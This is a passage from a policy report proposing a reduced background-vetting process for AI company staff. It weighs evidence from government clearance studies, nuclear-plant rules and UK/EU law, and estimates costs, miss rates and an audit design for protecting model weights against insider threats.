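In June 2026, the NRC proposed relaxing parts of this system. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the initial credit check but drop the repeated ones, which the NRC said "add little value" compared with criminal checks and observing people at work. The NRC cited operating experience but gave no figures. The proposal would also let plants repeat criminal checks less often if they enroll workers in a government monitoring service such as the FBI's Rap Back.

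The proposal would also cut the annual rate of random drug testing for most plant employees from 50 to 25 percent. The NRC has better evidence for this change. In about 35 years of data, contractors tested positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the plan as a whole would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists and that its purpose was to save reactor owners money.

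### Staff in the UK and the European Union

An AI company with offices in Europe can't rely on its American consent form alone there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an employer process criminal records only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorizes it, so an applicant's consent isn't enough and the rules differ by country. Regulators also doubt that applicants who need the job can freely refuse a check. In England and Wales, employers can request a basic criminal record check for any job, but it shows only convictions that aren't yet legally "spent". More detailed checks are limited to certain occupations, and forcing an applicant to obtain her own police record is generally a crime throughout the UK. British employers also generally can't ask about health before making a job offer.

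## A reduced vetting process for AI lab staff

The yield studies support a shorter vetting process than the government's for most AI company staff. The evidence is much weaker for staff who have lived abroad. For the few people who can copy the model weights, shortening the process saves too little to be worth the risk.

### Current practice and proposals

Anthropic told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risks. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it expected more attempts by "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that competitors and people working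 for foreign states could pressure employees after they joined.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had often been in touch with him and had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. The charge isn't a conviction, and it doesn't show whether better vetting would have helped. If the contact began after OpenAI hired him, no pre-hire check could have found it.

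The main proposals for AI companies grew out of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which RAND defined five levels of security. A company at level 5 could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" (getting a spy hired) among the ways to steal weights. RAND advised companies to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up insider threat programs. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly recommends giving employees only the access they need and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

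The most detailed plan for vetting AI lab staff is a draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). A company would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone would fill out a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government's questionnaire. At the top two levels, the company would also interview each person and their references. It would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than nuclear plants do.

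The draft introduces subject interviews and reference interviews at the same level, but the yield studies suggest separating them. Subject interviews were among the most productive sources and reference interviews were among the least, so a company should interview many more subjects than references.

Other proposals also vet employees more closely the more access they have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests checking only the immigration status of most foreign employees and whether they appear on government lists. People who work with unreleased models would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move the weights would undergo a review based on the federal adjudicative guidelines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect research ideas, which employees can take with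 them in their heads. It includes vetting to government standards at the top two of its five levels and suggests that companies might need the government's help with this vetting.

That help may be coming. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, work with DCSA to design screening for AI staff. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify which files the government would search or for whom.

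Some lab staff may eventually need federal security clearances. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA was considering rules in December 2026 that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. A company's own vetting couldn't replace a federal investigation for those jobs.

### A verdict on each component

The verdicts below are for staff with access to unreleased models or sensitive research code. "After a concern" means the company runs the check only if another one reveals a problem or leaves an important question open. The percentages for undisclosed issues come from Carney's sample of people with issues. The counts out of 409 are adverse items from cases in the 1980 survey that agencies resolved against the subject.

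| Component | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proof, repeated after hiring | Everyone | Impostors apply for remote jobs, and the yield studies didn't measure this benefit |
| Questionnaire | Everyone | Gave issue information in 60% of cases and guides the other checks |
| Subject interview | Everyone | Raised that share to 81% |
| Court records | Everyone, after a job offer | Local police and court checks revealed undisclosed issues in 3.3% of cases |
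| Police reports | After a concern | An arrest record can mislead without the details |
| FBI fingerprint search | Omit unless the law changes | Private companies usually can't get it |
| Credit report | Everyone in jobs where the law allows it | Revealed undisclosed issues in 7.2% of cases, for very little money |
| Past supervisors and coworkers | Everyone | Revealed undisclosed issues in 5.6% of cases and were the only source for about 25 of the 409 items |
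| Personnel files | Everyone, if the employer will release them | Revealed undisclosed issues in 3.8% of cases |
| Education records | Everyone, directly from the school | Confirm the applicant's history, though they revealed no hidden misconduct |
| Teachers and classmates | After a concern | The only source for about 1 of the 409 items |
| Former spouses | Everyone who has one | Revealed undisclosed issues in 12.3% of cases, the highest rate of any source |
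| Developed references | After a concern, with the exceptions below | The only source for about 14 of the 409 items |
| Listed references | Omit, except to find other witnesses | The only source for none of the 409 items |
| Neighbors | After a concern | Residence checks were the only source for about 3 of the 409 items |
| Residence records | Omit, except to fill a gap | Revealed no hidden issues in 556 cases |
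| Relatives | After a concern | The subject had usually disclosed what they reported |
| Medical records and psychological tests | Omit | High yields came from people whom investigators already had reason to ask about, and the law limits selective requests |
| Polygraph | Omit | Federal law bars it for screening |
| Public posts online | After a concern | No pilot measured what they add, and false matches are common |

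Whether to interview former spouses is the hardest decision. Many applicants will dislike a future employer phoning a former spouse, who may have reasons to lie. But the evidence for these interviews is better than for those with any other witness except a colleague, and most applicants don't have a former spouse. A company could reasonably decide that the intrusion is too great, but it then couldn't rely on the phasing trial's low rate of missed cases, because the trial kept these interviews.

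The interview matters more in a reduced process because there are fewer witnesses to fill in what it misses. In 1980, even trained investigators often failed to ask about problems that later counted against the subject. A company should give its interviewers a fixed list of topics and require them to cover every one. This costs almost nothing compared with interviewing more people.

### The simplest reduced process

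The simplest plan keeps identity proof, the questionnaire, a skilled interview, criminal and credit records, and contact with past supervisors. It drops neighbors, residence records and listed references. The 1980 survey suggests that a company would lose very little adverse information by dropping these sources. About 17 of the survey's 1,730 adverse items came only from residence checks or only from listed references, as did 3 of the 409 items in cases resolved against the subject. Counting items that both of these sources provided but no other source did would raise the losses slightly.

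However, the result depends on keeping developed references. If an agency had also dropped those and school checks, it would have lost 8 to 9 percent of the 409 items, although none of the 42 denials in the 1977 pilot depended on this group of sources alone.

Postponing interviews with developed references is safer than dropping them, because the company will still conduct the interviews whenever another check raises a concern. It can find these people without listed references by asking the engineer's former supervisor who else worked closely with her, and then asking those people the same question.

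### Who the studies left out

The trial's rate of missed cases comes from people who had already passed at least one investigation. In the Defense Department's 1995 sorting test, adjudicators decided against first-time applicants about three times as often as against people in reinvestigations. If missed information follows the same pattern, a lab vetting first-time applicants should expect to miss cases at about three times the trial's rate.

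Lab staff also differ from the people in the trial. Of the 391 people whose cases Kramer and colleagues used to count the misses, 74 percent were in the military and 25 percent worked for contractors. Military files may reveal drug use and arrests that a technology company's records wouldn't. Carney's sample is closer to lab staff in this respect, since 544 of its 1,028 people worked for contractors.

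Carney left out everyone under 28, a group that surely includes many AI researchers. This is less of a problem because half of the people in the 1980 survey were 29 or younger, and neighbors, teachers and listed references added little there too. The survey is very old, though, and a 24-year-old may have only one past supervisor and a short credit history. If a young applicant has never had a full-time job, the company should talk to a research adviser or internship supervisor instead.

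Foreign experience is a much bigger gap in the evidence. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That estimate covers top researchers, not all lab staff, but 96 percent of the trial's sample were US citizens by birth in the country. Only 14 of the 391 people were born abroad, and half of those had American parents. Even if investigators missed nothing about any of the 14, the true miss rate for people born abroad could be almost 20 percent.

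A US court search and credit report will probably find nothing on someone who moved to California last year, whatever she did before. The company shouldn't treat this as evidence of a clean record. It should instead start the second stage whenever US records cover less than, say, five of the applicant's last seven years. This rule should apply equally to an American who spent those years in London. The company would still need to show that the rule fits the job, because it would affect immigrants more than others.

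The second stage would then consist mainly of video interviews with developed references who knew the applicant abroad. These are more useful than the US figures suggest, because they may be the only independent account of several years of her life. But her home government may be able to pressure or coach witnesses who live there, so the company should look for former colleagues who have since moved elsewhere and find their contact details without her help. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and no yield study answers this.

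Foreign ties also complicate the rule on when to expand a case. In the trial, the original investigators closed cases in which the subject's wife was a Malaysian or German citizen, but the two evaluators would have expanded them. The investigators expanded other cases because of relatives in Barbados, Hungary or India, which the evaluators considered no reason for concern. Of the missed cases, the evaluators would also have closed only the one involving marriage to a British citizen.

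If experienced investigators disagreed about a few such cases, a lab with hundreds of them needs a more precise rule. Just Security points to a possible model in the US arms export regulations, which focus on "substantive contacts", including regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there. Under such a rule, Chinese nationality alone wouldn't trigger the second stage, but regular contact with a mother in Shanghai could. A lab would still have to decide which family contacts matter, or it might expand the investigation in nearly every case involving someone from China.

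### The recruit with a clean record

A foreign intelligence service that wants to place someone in an AI lab can choose a talented graduate with no debts, no arrests and excellent references. The people giving those references may be honest, because they know nothing about the arrangement. Restoring the interviews with neighbors wouldn't help much to detect such a person, so this threat is a weak argument for the longer process. Since the graduate could pass either process, there is strong reason not to treat anyone who passes as safe.

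The government may know things that a company can't find out. Intelligence files might show, for example, that a company on the applicant's résumé is a front. But a witness told the Senate that California's law on investigative reports can prevent companies from buying such checks, because they would have to let the applicant see the result. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an applicant whom the government had confused with someone else might lose the job without being able to correct the mistake. Any such program would need an independent official to review the evidence on the applicant's behalf.

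Limiting what one person can do is a more dependable defense. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, so a planted employee would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. It would also require some staff to report foreign contacts, which could help with people who come under pressure after they join.

Giving fewer people access also reduces the number who need vetting. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. A company that gives 2,000 people access to something valuable has to vet all 2,000. It also has to look for copies of the weights that its security team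 doesn't know about, which RAND warned researchers may keep.

### An example with 2,000 employees

Suppose a lab puts 2,000 employees through the reduced process, and each employee who goes to the second stage adds 2.4 interviews with references and neighbors, the number Kramer and colleagues used. The table shows the results if 15 percent of employees go to the second stage, as in the trial, and if 23 percent do, as in earlier research. The last row assumes that 600 employees have mostly blank US records and all go to the second stage, along with 23 percent of the other 1,400.

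A "miss" is a closed case in which the skipped interviews would have revealed something relevant. The trial's miss rate was 4 in 391, or about 1 percent.

| Expansion rule | Cases expanded | Interviews saved | Misses at the trial's rate | At three times that rate | At five times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 4,080 | 17 | 52 | 87 |
| 23% | 460 | 3,696 | 16 | 47 | 79 |
| 23%, plus everyone with blank records | 922 | 2,587 | 11 | 33 | 55 |

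The last row probably overstates the misses, because the people most likely to have undiscovered problems would no longer be among the closed cases. But the expansion doesn't guarantee that investigators will find those problems.

Most missed problems would presumably be minor, but the trial couldn't rule out a serious one in up to about 0.8 percent of closed cases. In the first row, that would be 13 of 1,700 people, and the rate could easily be higher among first-time applicants.

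The savings are smaller than they look. If each interview takes an hour of staff time, including scheduling and notes, 4,080 interviews would take one person about two years. At the trial's rate, the lab would spend about 235 hours on interviews to find one more case with relevant information. It would take 78 hours at three times that rate and 47 hours at five times.

Whether these interviews are worth the time depends on the job. It makes little sense to spend 78 hours to learn that an employee may be behind on the bills if that employee can see only one project's code. But suppose 100 of the 2,000 employees can copy the weights. Interviewing references and neighbors for all 100 would take at most 240 hours, or six weeks for one person. That is a small amount of work to vet the people who could do the most damage, so the lab should interview developed references for all of them, even if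 nothing else raises a concern. It could also interview neighbors, though the case for doing so is weaker.

For everyone else, speed and privacy are better reasons for the shorter process than saving money. An applicant with other offers may not wait while an investigator tries to reach her neighbors, most of whom will have nothing useful to report.

### Checking the omissions

A lab doesn't have to guess which row or column of the table applies to it. It could run the skipped interviews on a random sample of closed cases, as the Defense Security Service did in the trial, with a few improvements:

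1. The reviewer reads the first-stage file and records a decision before anyone conducts the extra interviews. In the trial, the same evaluators assessed both stages of each reopened case, so the later interviews may have influenced their view of the first stage.
2. A computer selects closed cases at random, and the lab postpones the employee's access to its most valuable information until the audit is complete.
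3. Interviewers contact developed references, listed references and neighbors without knowing whether the case is an audit or an ordinary second stage.
4. The reviewer reads the new material and decides again. The lab counts how often the interviews revealed something relevant and, separately, how often they changed the decision.

None of the yield studies directly measured how often decisions changed. Counting changed decisions would show whether the missed information mattered, without relying on an evaluator's impression. One changed decision in a sample of 200 would suggest eight or nine among 1,700 closed cases.

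Auditing 200 cases would take about 480 interviews, which is 12 percent of the saving in the first row of the table. If the audit found relevant information in 6 of the 200, the estimated miss rate would be 3 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 1.1 to 6.4 percent). A lab could then tell whether its miss rate was much higher than the trial's. The audit would reveal less about serious problems, because even if it found none in 200 cases, there could still be as many as two dozen among the 1,700.

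A random sample would also include too few people from some groups. If the lab sampled 60 people under 28 and found nothing, the true rate for that group could still be almost 5 percent. The lab should sample more heavily from younger staff and those who have lived abroad, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. It should oversample these groups only for measurement, and ask everyone the same interview questions.

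The consent form should tell all applicants that the company may select them for extra interviews. This is legally safer than asking for consent later. It also preserves some of the incentive to be candid, because applicants can't be sure that the company won't speak to their friends.

The lab should also record what the second stage reveals in the cases it expands, which Kramer and colleagues didn't report for the trial. If neighbors almost never add anything even in those cases, the lab can drop them. If developed references often change the decision, the lab should expand more cases.

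Labs could learn more by combining their audit results. If five labs each audited 200 cases and found no serious problems in the combined sample of 1,000, the true rate of such problems would probably be below 0.3 percent. The labs would need to share only their counts, not names or files.
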